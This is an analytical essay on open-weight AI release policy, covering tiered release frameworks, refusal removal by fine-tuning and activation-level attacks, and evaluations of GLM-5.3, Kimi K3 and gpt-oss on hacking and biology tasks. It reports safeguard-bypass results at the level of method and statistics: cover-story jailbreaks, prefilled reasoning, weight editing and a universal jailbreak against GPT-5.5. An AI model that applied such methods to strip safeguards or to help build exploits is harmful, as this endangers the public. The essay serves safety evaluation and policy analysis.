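A middle position decides release case by case. A developer tests each model with its refusals removed, and the results determine whether it publishes the weights, offers restricted access or withholds the model. In a detailed version that Tse and colleagues set out in November 2026, the decision also depends on the state of society's defences. Z.AI, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, releases open-weight models, including GLM-5.3. It would have to follow these rules, but it also has an interest in rules that allow some releases.

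### Four dimensions and four kinds of actor

Tse and colleagues want developers to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment** means the setting in which people use the model, including the field, the local law and any oversight. The developer of a closed model controls much of this. Once the weights are public, one person may run the model in a hospital and another at home with no oversight at all.
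- **Threat source** means whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. Malicious users are the obvious case, but the term also covers human error and faults in the model.
- **Enabling capability** means the abilities that make a particular harm possible when no safeguards are in place. The most important are "bottleneck capabilities", which largely decide whether an attack can succeed.
- **Societal resilience** means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because its computer systems are secure or because companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for.

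The first three factors together determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb, so the same weights could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable a few years later. Any help the release gives defenders counts towards resilience.

The framework divides potential threat sources into four kinds of actor. Ordinary users use published jailbreaks and ready-made tools without changing the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine. Professional teams can fine-tune all of a model's weights and build the model into larger software systems. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of the company that made the model.

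A developer that keeps its weights private can try to deny some of these people access, but publishing the weights gives all of them access at once. Ordinary users can download a derivative that a professional team has made, so an evaluator can't dismiss a danger just because few people could make the dangerous version themselves.

For these reasons, Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Monitoring and account bans reduce some of the risk from closed models, and outsiders have less scope to make those models more capable. The framework does not specify how much lower the thresholds should be. If a developer has already measured what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning, lowering the threshold might also count part of the danger twice, because the test score already reflects it.

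### One model in three zones

Before release, evaluators should attack the model themselves by fine-tuning it, editing its weights and altering its activations. This gives a better estimate of the most an attacker could get from the model than an ordinary test, in which evaluators only send requests and read the answers and so find only a minimum. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger, so tests that leave refusals intact would become more misleading.

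The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the model's refusals or fine-tunes it for harm, and the developer publishes the weights with documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer might give access to vetted researchers and auditors, or offer the model as a hosted service while deciding whether to publish. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a threshold set in advance for a field such as hacking or biology, and the developer then suspends the release until a new evaluation.

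Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and sets the yellow line at 20 completed tasks and the red line at 50. These numbers are invented, and the framework gives no such figures. With its refusals intact, the model refuses 95 tasks and completes two of the other five. With its refusals removed, it attempts all 100 and completes 40. After further training in hacking, it completes 55.

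| State of the model during the test | Tasks completed | Zone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals intact | 2 | Green | Publish the weights |
| Refusals removed | 40 | Yellow | Restrict or stage access |
| Refusals removed, further training in hacking | 55 | Red | Suspend release |

A developer who counted refusals as a safeguard would publish this model. Users could then complete 40 tasks with it by using an activation-level attack, and a capable team could raise that to 55. Under the framework, however, the developer must assess open weights by what a well-resourced actor could get out of them, so it uses the score of 55 and suspends the release. It might still offer the model as a monitored service, where refusals and account bans count as safeguards. Better defences could later justify a higher red line.

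On this view, the attack does not rule out open release. A model that completed only ten tasks with its refusals removed, and 15 after further training, would still be rated green. The attack also helps evaluators, because removing refusals is so cheap that no developer can cite cost as a reason not to test a model without them.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a test of this kind that the company ran on two of its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company trained the refusals out of both models and tested the altered versions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking tasks. Four outside organisations also examined the models before release. The company concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. This comparison uses the latest open models as its baseline, so it can miss a gradual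 rise in risk. Tse and colleagues would try to catch such a rise by periodically reviewing the cumulative trend.

### Who sets the thresholds

*Beyond the Binary*, which the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels wrote in 2025 and posted in February 2026, proposes a similar system of tiers but puts the burden of proof more firmly on the developer. Developers could release a model only as openly as they had shown to be safe, and a model they could not release safely "must not be released at all".

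It also gives outsiders a larger role. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods with experts in fields such as chemical weapons. One template is the UK institute's "safety case", which combines a precise claim that a system is safe with the evidence and reasoning behind it. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a closed environment, without ever receiving the weights.

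The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks. The evaluation should include the usual tests for closed models and additional tests that account for the removal of safeguards. The report has no zones or tiers, however, and makes no specific policy recommendations.

Tse and colleagues cite that report for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, which makes it sound more favourable to release than it is. The report says this only about models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous", and adds that the answer depends on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Omitting the limit on capability matters because the framework concerns frontier models, which are the most likely to be capable enough to be dangerous.

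### Judgement and self-assessment

People who want dangerous models withheld can object that the zones are less definite than they look. Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, and they expect different people to reach different conclusions about the same model. *Beyond the Binary* cites two reports to show how far expert assessments can diverge. The US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both concluded that AI could not yet fully automate the creation of a biological threat. But RAND, which examined general-purpose language models, treated the danger as much more urgent than the National Academies, which concentrated on specialised biological design tools. A developer who wanted to publish could rely on the National Academies' more reassuring report.

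A fixed numerical limit would still require judgement, because somebody has to choose the scoring method, and no score measures how quickly hospitals repair their software. But judgement constrains a developer only if the developer commits to the criteria before seeing the results. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next.

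The more serious weakness is that developers assess their own models. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access, but they specifically require a third-party audit only for releases that exceed the best closed models. GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models, so that requirement would not have applied to it. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release because Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks, a delay that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. They rely on Z.AI's own statement that it completed the safety work, but Anthropic's criticism of the released model's safeguards calls that statement into question.

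Outside assessments give little reason to trust every developer's judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the last two are known for their open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* points out that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, but these too are a company's own policy.

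Supporters of conditional release can answer that a government institute could run the same tests and apply the same zones. That would meet the objection, but the institute would need access to the models before release. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

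### Conditions that end with publication

Most of the precautions in the yellow zone, such as vetting users and withdrawing their access, are no longer possible once the developer publishes the weights. Controlled downloads depend on every approved user keeping the file secure, since one leaked copy is enough to make the model public. Licence terms offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Chinese researchers used one of Meta's models for military purposes, which its licence prohibited. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only wider measures, such as better defences and action by hosting sites.

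The position can withstand this objection if developers treat the yellow zone as a reason to wait. They can use the time to look for dangers and let defenders prepare, then publish only when the model would be acceptable without the restrictions. Some precautions may last longer, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, though how well safeguards in the weights withstand tampering is a separate question. The law can also place duties on people who alter a model. Under the EU's rules, someone who changes a general-purpose model significantly enough becomes its provider. That rule may influence an identifiable company, but probably not someone who uploads a derivative anonymously.

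### Delay and gatekeeping

Supporters of openness object that tests and conditions do harm, because every week of delay deprives defenders of a tool they could be using. Z.AI's founder, Tang Jie, argued in July 2026, a few months before the company co-wrote the framework, that security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

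Testing also costs money. Casper and colleagues note that tampering tests are hard to run on thousands of models because fine-tuning takes so much computing power. A large company can pay for this more easily than a university or a start-up, so strict testing might concentrate open development among a few companies.

Whoever controls the tests could also use them for purposes other than safety. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes a move towards tiered rules for open models in China. According to Popa, the government was considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models. A foreign user would struggle to tell whether a model was withheld because it had failed a safety test or because the state wanted to keep it at home.

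Supporters of tests can reasonably reply that the cost would be limited, because the framework applies only to models near the frontier in dangerous fields. That excludes nearly all of the more than 200,000 text-generation models that Hugging Face hosted in 2025. Models well below the frontier would need only simplified evaluation. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) also recommends that regulators choose the least burdensome of several equally effective tests, which would require researchers to record how much each test costs and how much it reveals.

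The reply to the objection about delay depends on how quickly defenders can act. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called Delangue's claim overstated and told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Giving defenders early access would help the hospital more than releasing the weights to everyone at once, provided the hospital is one of the defenders given access. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages must move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* warns that a single serious misuse "could end openness altogether", which gives supporters of openness their own reason to accept some delay.

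The worry about gatekeeping is harder to answer, because somebody would still decide who gets access. Published criteria and cooperation between national institutes would make it more difficult to disguise a political decision as a safety finding, but they would not remove that power. *Beyond the Binary* concedes that some models may become too capable to release safely at any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without them.

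## What the attack adds to older ways of removing refusals

The newer attack has done more to make removing refusals easier for people without machine learning training than to make it cheaper. Figures from 2023 and 2024 support the claim that removal was already cheap, but it was easy only for people with some of that training. The view that the case for release is unchanged depends on removal having already been both cheap and easy.

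### Costs in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 two teams showed how little fine-tuning was needed to remove refusals. One team, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, made it answer nearly any harmful request. A small Llama 2 model lost most of its refusals after training on 100 examples or fewer. Harmless training data also weakened both models' refusals, though less severely, so a company can unintentionally publish a derivative with weaker safeguards.

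In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) altered a much larger model for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The altered model refused only five of 520 harmful requests in one test, and its score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, rose from 62% to 63%.

Fine-tuning then became even cheaper. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed most refusals from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Volkov estimated that removal had taken hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023.

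The table sets these results beside the activation-level attack. All of them are now history, since developers have released much larger models since then.

| Source and date | Method | Model | Computing cost | Example answers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, October 2023 | Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under $0.20 | 10 | Answered nearly any harmful request |
| Lermen and colleagues, October 2023 | Fine-tuning | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion weights | Under $200, including data | A generated set | Refused about 1% of harmful requests |
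| Arditi and colleagues, June 2024 | Activation-level attack | A model with 70 billion weights | Under $5 | None | Removed most refusals |
| Volkov, July 2024 | Fine-tuning | Llama 3, 70 billion weights | Under $2.50 | Thousands | Refused far fewer harmful requests |

The prices are upper limits for different models, so they do not show which method was cheapest. But if fine-tuning a model of this size cost less than $2.50 in the summer of 2024, no other method could have saved an attacker more than that. Even the previous year's $200 would hardly have stopped a serious attacker.

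The newer attack was also no more thorough than fine-tuning. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Arditi and colleagues obtained harmful answers to 63% of the requests in a standard test, but only 4% when they kept the model's default system prompt, which anyone with the weights can leave out. Fine-tuning had left the same model refusing about 1% of requests, although the two teams used different requests and scored the answers differently. Fine-tuning can also be used on a closed model if the developer offers it to customers, whereas the activation-level attack requires the weights.

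The attack and the older methods do similar damage to a model's general abilities. Arditi and colleagues found a drop on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, and an earlier team had also found one after fine-tuning refusals away.

### Data and skill

The activation-level attack takes less data preparation than fine-tuning. To fine-tune away refusals, someone has to collect harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and Volkov used sets of about 5,000 and 18,000 such pairs. The activation-level attack requires no answers. This advantage is modest, since ten examples were enough to fine-tune away GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but it makes the attack easier to automate.

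The larger change came in late 2025, when a developer published software that automated the whole process. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes the effect on Hugging Face. People published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before the software came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of known producers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. People who used the software were also more likely to alter a second model than people who altered models by fine-tuning.

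The software explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new altered models in the first quarter of 2026, and the other 46% was probably still more than the old monthly total. More people were interested by then, and they had more open-weight models to work on.

In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, said that removing refusals was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it. That can be true only of small models, because a $400 laptop cannot hold a large one.

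The attack mainly helped people who could not already fine-tune a model. It also let one person alter many more models. 10a Labs found a producer who had altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

### Larger and newer models

The open-weight models in the early studies had at most 72 billion weights. Some of today's have hundreds of billions or more, and many have a different internal design. According to one account from July 2026, removing refusals at this scale is uncertain and often degrades the model. Experiments published that year support the claim that removal is uncertain better than the claim that it often degrades the model.

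*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports a drop in refusals of 41 to 89 percentage points, depending on the test, in a model with 320 billion weights, with no detected loss of capability. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) covers 24 models with up to a trillion weights. Some lost refusals of every kind and others resisted completely, but no model's MMLU score fell by more than 2.8 points. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares older and newer releases in five pairs. The newer releases were not uniformly harder to alter. Depending on the pair and the method, they kept from 26 points less refusal than the older ones to 37 points more.

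These results show that an attempt on a particular model may fail. But Hadetskyi and colleagues applied one fixed procedure to all 24 models, and Young gave every method the same limited budget. Both therefore measured what a set amount of effort achieves, whereas an attacker whose first attempt fails can try another method. Size alone offers little protection. Altered versions of the trillion-weight Kimi K2 were already public in mid-2026, and Hadetskyi and colleagues report that these versions refused between 0% and 20% of harmful requests.

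Money does not seem to be a serious obstacle at the frontier either. Anthropic spent $4,400 to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, far more than any removal cost in 2023 or 2024, but a small company or a criminal group could afford that.

The claim about degradation is harder to settle because the answer depends on what researchers measure. Exam scores barely change, but that doesn't rule out a loss. Shi and colleagues' MMLU result is statistically compatible with a drop of up to 3.7 points. Shi's and Hadetskyi's teams both work for companies and give security work as a reason for wanting models that do not refuse, so independent tests of the altered models would be useful.

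### Effects on judgement

Examinations can also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave two models and their altered versions identical briefings on 60 Polish companies and asked whether each share price would rise or fall over the next week. The experiment covered 18 weeks and produced 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused this task, so a method that removed only refusals should not have changed the predictions.

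In both model families, the altered version predicted a rise more often than the original, by 12.2 percentage points in the first and 7.4 in the second. Both altered versions also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to argue against their own predictions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in the first family and rose by about 11 points out of 100 in the second. None of the four versions, original or altered, showed any skill at prediction.

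This evidence comes from one task and two mid-sized models, both altered by the same producer. Still, it helps explain why researchers can disagree about whether an altered model is intact. Those who report that it is have usually tested it with exam-style questions, while those who find that it behaves differently have watched it make choices.

Careless packaging can also look like damage from the attack. In an earlier trial, Fafuła compared an original and an altered model that had been compressed in different ways, and the main finding did not hold in a cleaner comparison. In the later study, one altered model came with an outdated file that garbled the instructions it received, so Fafuła had to discard the results and repeat that part of the experiment. Someone who downloads an altered model and finds it worse than the original may be seeing a packaging fault.

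Side effects might make an altered model less dependable on long tasks that require judgement. But these side effects do not restore the model's refusals, and a user who dislikes one altered version can often download another.

### Why one published copy matters more than the price

Most users can download a version of the model with refusals already removed, so the price of removing them matters mainly because it affects whether anyone publishes such a version.

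Suppose that *n* people are able to remove a model's refusals, and that each of them independently publishes the result with probability *p*. The probability that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.01, so that 99 out of 100 capable people keep the altered model to themselves or never make one, the probability that at least one person releases it is about 39% when *n* is 50 and about 99% when *n* is 500. These inputs are invented, but in this example an easier attack matters if it raises the number of capable people from 50 to 500, because a derivative goes from possible to nearly certain. Raising the number from 500 to 5,000 barely changes the probability, though the derivative will probably appear sooner and people will have more versions to choose from.

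Fine-tuning had probably raised the number well past 500 for small, popular models before the activation-level attack existed. The attack is more likely to have made a difference for the largest models, which fewer people have the hardware to alter. The formula also assumes that people decide independently. If a hosting site's rules or shared caution deterred many of them at once, the true probability would be lower.

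The cost of removing refusals is negligible when spread over everyone who downloads the altered model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports an average of 15,461 downloads for each altered model on Hugging Face. At that average, even the $200 removal of 2023 would cost only 1.3 cents per download, so reducing the price to $2.50 would save about a cent per download.

Altered models also last because other people copy them, and the copies stay available even if the original disappears. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each altered model an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on ordinary computers. The people who repackage models are mostly not the ones who alter them. Production is widely spread, and 61% of producers have published only one altered model, but three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies.

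The same research suggests that easy access to altered models does more to spread their use than easy removal of refusals does. 10a Labs found that the number of new programs built on these models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as ready-to-run copies were becoming easier to install and months before the automated removal software appeared. This timing does not prove that easier installation caused the faster growth, but it rules out the later surge in production of altered models as the cause.

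### Counting the derivatives

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Michigan Public reports that there were over 6,000 models altered by the activation-level attack in May, up from about 600 in 2024, and that they now outnumber models altered in other ways.

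Other counts are higher because they include different things. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* used a broader definition and had already counted 11,598 by March 2025. Many entries in these totals are copies of one another, so the totals do not show how many distinct models exist. Counts based on labels also miss altered models whose producers do not label them as altered.

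The older count supports the view that the attack changed little, because it shows that thousands of derivatives were available well before removal became automatic. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Someone who wanted a model without refusals in early 2025 already had many to choose from, though none as capable as those released since.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this differed from offering altered models to everyone. Andy Arditi's team had concluded in 2024 that the attack did not substantially change the risk of open release. Discussing whether the site should allow such models, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

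### The cost of running a large model

The activation-level attack lowers the cost of removing refusals but not the cost of running the model. One person pays for the removal once, while every user has to keep paying to run the model, and a modified model is of no use to someone who cannot run it.

The difference is small for a model that fits on a laptop, and producers favour such models. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights. Easy removal has therefore had much of its effect on models far less capable than the leading ones.

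For a large model, hardware is a greater obstacle than removing refusals. The 320-billion-weight model that Shi and colleagues altered takes up about 320 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and they say altering it requires eight high-end data-centre processors. Running the model at full size requires roughly the same class of machine, whether or not it refuses requests. Compression lowers the requirement but usually reduces quality. For a model of Mythos's size, Lambert's rough estimate is $10,000 a day, so even a $4,400 removal would be a minor expense by comparison.

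People can avoid buying hardware by paying someone else to run the model. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered model and sells access to unrestricted ones from 20 cents per million input tokens. Almost anyone can afford such a service, but the company running it could monitor requests and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can, if it chose to or the law required it.

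## How much a model without refusals helps an attacker

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker only the help that those refusals were holding back. Suppose a model could complete a share *a* of some set of harmful tasks, and refuses a share *r* of the requests to attempt them. If it refuses the tasks it could complete as often as the ones it couldn't, the original model completes *a* × (1 − *r*) of them and the version without refusals completes *a*. Removing the refusals therefore adds:

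*a* × *r*

Removing refusals helps an attacker little if the model is weak or rarely refuses. The relevant *r* is the share of requests that the model still refuses after the attacker has tried easy alternatives such as rewording. Evaluators have measured how well several recent open-weight models can hack and how often they refuse hacking requests, but the evidence on biology is older and less complete.

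### What GLM-5.3 can do

Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release in April. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build an attack that exploits the flaw. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be due to chance, so the test does not show that either model is better.

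In another test, models had to take control of an open-source program in each of 100 tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. That is plausible given the ExploitBench result, but four successes in 100 tasks would be weak evidence on their own.

ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one, which is an early stage of many real attacks. In a separate session, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, which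 would have cost $20.40 on Z.AI's own service. Each session had a professional researcher in charge, and two successes give little idea of how often such attempts fail.

Epoch AI ran a more systematic experiment, reported in Ament, Edelman and Barry's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). Mozilla publishes fixes to the Firefox browser's source code some time before users receive them, and the experiment tested whether GLM-5.3 could work backwards from those fixes to attack users in the meantime. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model had a copy of the current Firefox version, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release date. After an initial instruction it worked without help, and it built a working attack on each of the six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October.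 Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

The six attacks were not fully independent. According to a Russian-language account, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), the model rediscovered the same unpublished flaw each time and used it to escape the browser's sandbox. Mozilla closed the flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, according to the same account. So GLM-5.3 could reliably attack one major browser for about six weeks, but not every well-defended program.

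CAISI's assessment in September put GLM-5.3 well behind the leading American models, although Anthropic had found it nearly equal to Mythos Preview. The results differ partly because CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models it had tested by then, while Mythos Preview was five months old when Anthropic published its comparison. The two organisations also scored ExploitBench differently.

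*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 longer attack scenarios based on real incidents. In each one, the model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of the 13 at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though closed models had begun to show similar progress in December 2025.

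Irregular also found that memorized code may inflate scores on some tests of hacking ability. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed parts of the original code from memory, which could help it see what had changed. A model that finds flaws this way may do worse on private software it has never seen. The finding does not apply directly to the 13 attack scenarios, which tested different skills.

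### Hacking tasks that the models did not refuse

These results measure what the models can do. Removing refusals helps an attacker only if the models would otherwise have refused, and they mostly did not refuse hacking tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two refusal tests with very different results.

In the first, CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Because many security tasks have legitimate uses, CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

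In the second test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. The tasks were the kind of work an attacker needs done, but the instructions did not mention a crime. The model's refusals therefore depended heavily on the user admitting to a bad purpose, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

A joint assessment by the British and American institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found much the same in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. The network had about 20 machines, and a complete attack required 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

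That network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the target. Kimi K3 also failed to achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. The best models averaged 20. Lack of ability, not refusals, limited Kimi K3 in these tests.

GLM-5.3 was more capable but no more likely to refuse. Irregular tested the version Z.AI officially released, with its refusals intact, and the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. Anthropic found that the model did refuse when a user asked outright for an attack on a critical system. Anthropic then tried three ways around those refusals in a simulated setting, 50 times each. A cover story about an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time. Controlling the start of the model's reasoning,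 which Anthropic's own service does not permit, worked 92% of the time. Editing the weights to remove the refusals worked every time.

| Evaluator | Model | Request | Response of the unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Ten exploit-building tasks | Never refused |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | Exploit building and an attack on a simulated network | Attempted both |
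| Irregular, as Pogorelec reports | GLM-5.3 | 13 attack scenarios | Never refused |
| Anthropic, as Vonk reports | GLM-5.3 | A simulated attack with a cover story | Complied 64% of the time |

Removing the refusals therefore raised compliance by 36 percentage points compared with using a cover story that takes a minute to write. That figure overstates the benefit to an attacker who is willing to retry. If each attempt with the cover story had an independent 64% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. Someone who runs the model privately can retry as often as they like, because nobody can close their account.

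Editing the weights still has some advantages for an attacker. They can state plainly what they want instead of inventing a story, and the model is more dependable when a program sends it thousands of requests without a person watching. Anthropic's edited model kept its score on science questions, and the company estimated that an experienced team could repeat the work for about $1,200, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic had spent.

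These findings support Arditi and colleagues' view that the attack itself changes little, at least for hacking, but not the further claim that releasing such a model is safe. If GLM-5.3 will build exploits with its refusals in place, its release gave attackers that ability immediately. A developer could train the next model to refuse exploit work more consistently. That would raise *r* and make removing refusals more useful to attackers, but it would also make the official version less useful to security testers who do the same work legitimately.

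CAISI measured capabilities only with each model's own refusals in place, though it switched off the separate filters around the American models. In biology, such a test could seriously underestimate what a model can do once its refusals are removed. The effect on GLM-5.2's exploit-building score is probably small, because the model refused none of the ten tasks in the refusal test.

### Biology

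GLM-5.2 was more cautious about biology. It answered fewer of CAISI's private set of sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but still far more than the American models, and in greater detail. Public jailbreaks did not help much here either, and often made its answers less detailed. Removing the refusals could therefore produce answers that an ordinary user would struggle to get by rewording the question.

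CAISI scored how fully the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A model that refuses a question might otherwise have answered it correctly or given a confident but wrong answer. To find out, an evaluator has to remove the refusals and have experts grade the answers.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI went further and trained copies of gpt-oss to be dangerous. For biology, it trained the model with web access on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, it used practice exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. This is a harsher test than an activation-level attack, which cannot add skills.

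Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than they could with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Removing the model's refusals alone would probably have added less, since this training was a determined attempt to make it dangerous.

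The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance. Since o3 had outscored most expert virologists, a model can fall short of it and still know a great deal. OpenAI also ran the study on a model it wanted to release. It had filtered hazardous biological material out of that model's training data, so the result may not apply to models whose developers did no such filtering.

The study is also old for such a fast-moving field. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's general ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, several months after gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' tests of its Inkling models are newer, but they measured only how much releasing those models would add to what existing open-weight models already provide. Neither the study nor these tests show how much biological help GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would give without refusals.

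Size adds another reason not to rely on tests of older models. The formula *a* × *r* suggests why the gap between safeguarded and altered models widens as models grow, as the evidence that Tse and colleagues cite indicates. Suppose a small model and a large one both refuse 90% of harmful requests, and that without refusals the small one would complete 10% of a set of tasks and the large one 60%. Removing the refusals raises the small model's score from 1% to 10%, a gain of nine points. It raises the large model's score from 6% to 60%, a gain of 54 points. Both developers could truthfully report the same refusal rate. (The figures are invented.)

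By the same reasoning, the gap between an original model and an altered one would stay small in fields where models seldom refuse, however large the models become. A single verdict on whether refusals matter would therefore be misleading. For exploit building with GLM-5.2, the gap is probably close to zero. For biology it could be large, and it would grow with each more knowledgeable model unless developers also removed the knowledge.

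The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a larger gap in test scores would not necessarily mean more attacks. Someone making a pathogen has to do the physical work themselves, while a model can do much of the work of attacking a browser. An open-weight model with the same test score in both fields could therefore be much more immediately useful to a hacker.

### What closed services miss and what they can see

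Attackers can also get help from closed models. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, on 95 narrow hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was among the strongest models the institute had tested, and the second to complete one of the simulated attacks in full. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for it, a single method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. While that jailbreak worked, the model's refusals would have done little to stop anyone who knew it.

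Anthropic reports that none of its three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Claude refused when given the cover story, which any user of either model can try. The other two methods require access that Anthropic does not give its customers, so they don't compare how well the models themselves resist. Withholding that access is one of the main advantages of a closed model, so the results are still a fair comparison of what an attacker can do. They don't show that Claude's trained refusals would survive if somebody had the weights, or that no other jailbreak works on Claude.

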